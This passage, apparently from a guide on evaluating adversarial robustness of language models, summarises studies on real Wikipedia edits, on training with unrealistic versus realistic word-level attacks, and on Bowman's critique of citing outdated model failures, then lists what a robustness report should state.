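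Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, 2025) tested models on changes that nobody had designed to fool them. They took reading-comprehension datasets based on Wikipedia and replaced the passages with later revisions by Wikipedia's editors. They left the questions unchanged and kept a revised passage only if it still contained the stored answer to at least one question.

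On the two SQuAD datasets, these edits lowered the F1 scores of 16 BERT-type models by 0.2% to 1.5% of their original values. On SQuAD 2.0, the team found 384 cases in which an edit made at least one model change from a right answer to a wrong one. After removing duplicates, they had people check 210 of these cases, and 86% were valid. Valid failures were therefore too rare to lower the average much. Some edits also turned wrong answers into right ones.

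Wu and colleagues then built two test sets from edits that had fooled the BERT-type models. The score of a November 2024 version of GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other, so the newer model shared some of the older models' weaknesses. These drops don't measure how often GPT-4o would fail on edited passages in general, because the researchers had selected passages already known to cause trouble.

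Everyday edits can also lower scores more on other tasks. Thirteen small open-weight language models lost an average of 22% of their original scores on DROP, which requires reasoning with numbers, although the researchers had not selected the edits for causing failures. But the researchers checked the edits' validity only on SQuAD 2.0, so some of the loss on DROP may come from edits that changed the right answer.

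### Training on unrealistic changes

Developers may prefer to make a model more robust by training it on a fast, simple attack, even if the resulting texts look unnatural. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this protects a model against more realistic attacks.

The team treated DeepWordBug's misspellings as unrealistic, and the synonym substitutions of TextFooler and PWWS as realistic. DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds per example, compared with 0.7 for TextFooler. The team trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on ordinary data alone or with added examples from either DeepWordBug or TextFooler. For the items each model originally got right, the table shows how many it still got right under attack.

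| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | With DeepWordBug | With TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

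Training on DeepWordBug helped every time, but always less than training on TextFooler. The largest gap was 24 points, for tweets attacked with TextFooler. (The paper's summary gives 16.94 points, which is the largest gap for PWWS.) Training for up to four times as long, with new DeepWordBug examples each time, did not close the gap. Even the models trained on TextFooler's examples failed on more than half of the items.

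Dyrmishi and colleagues found that TextFooler's examples were more spread out in the model's internal representation of the texts. They conclude that DeepWordBug's examples left parts of that space uncovered, which would explain why adding more of them didn't help.

Researchers disagree about whether synonym attacks are realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues say these attacks satisfy the four constraints proposed by Morris and colleagues, but Morris and colleagues had found that TextFooler, a synonym attack, often violates them. A proofreading program filtered out only 7.3% of TextFooler's successful examples, compared with 87.4% of DeepWordBug's, which supports calling synonym attacks realistic. Chen and colleagues take almost the opposite view, because they think real attackers use simple character edits most.

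The experiment is therefore better evidence about misspellings and word substitutions than about realism. Training on misspellings gave only partial protection against word substitutions. A company that expects its users to misspell words would learn more by testing against misspellings than against word substitutions.

The results also varied by field. When Dyrmishi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a detector of traffic from hijacked computers, training on unrealistic examples protected it completely against the realistic attack. The same approach gave a malware detector little or no protection. Wu and colleagues found that training on artificial character and word changes generally helped BERT-type models cope with real Wikipedia edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. Protection against one kind of change may not carry over to another, so developers need to test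 whether it does.

### Old failures and newer models

Researchers can also mislead readers by citing a real failure after the models have changed, which is Bowman's complaint about citations of Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment. Later models did much better on the same tests, as these F1 scores show:

| Model | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
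| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

XLNet still scored 20 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary questions, so the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared.

Bowman quotes a 2020 paper that used the 2017 result to support a general claim about "current deep learning systems" without mentioning which models had failed.

Part of the problem is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Someone reading the literature would therefore compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of much older ones. The difference in performance can be large. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, while DeBERTa, a later model with a similar design, scored 96%.

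Bowman thinks understating what models can do causes practical problems. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say such systems don't understand language. It may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Underestimating current models also makes it harder to prepare for more capable ones.

However, relying on clean accuracy alone had led to exaggerated claims. Bowman acknowledges that experiments such as Jia and Liang's overturned earlier success stories and showed that standard evaluations could give an unrealistically positive picture. Exaggerated claims can encourage companies to use unreliable systems where mistakes do serious harm. He cites a 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had matched human translators, which he considers a severe overstatement.

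He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. He doesn't propose the same rule for successes, because developers try to preserve successes in the next generation of models and remove failures. Good adversarial scores, though, can also become outdated as attacks improve.

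### What a report should state

A reader who wants to apply an adversarial score to a model in use needs at least five pieces of information:

- **Model and date:** the exact version, its settings and the date of the test, because a newer version may behave differently.
- **Perturbations:** the changes allowed, how many the attack could make, and whether it searched for damaging ones or picked them at random. A claim about ordinary use also needs an estimate of how often such changes occur.
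- **Access:** whether the attacker saw the model's parameters, its confidence scores or only its decisions, and how many queries the attacker could make.
- **Validity check:** who checked the altered texts, how many they checked and what share they rejected.
- **Intended use:** who will supply the inputs, whether they have a reason to make the model fail, and what a failure would cost.

The shop from the beginning of this section could report that it tested the September 2026 version of its review classifier on typos copied from its customers' messages. It chose the typos at random without querying the classifier, and two people confirmed that all 200 altered reviews kept their original labels. The classifier's accuracy was 94% on reviews without typos and 91% on the same reviews with typos. About the shop's reviews overall, the report would add that 8% contain typos. A reader could estimate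 that typos lower the classifier's overall accuracy by about 0.24 percentage points, and would know that the test had not covered deliberate attacks.
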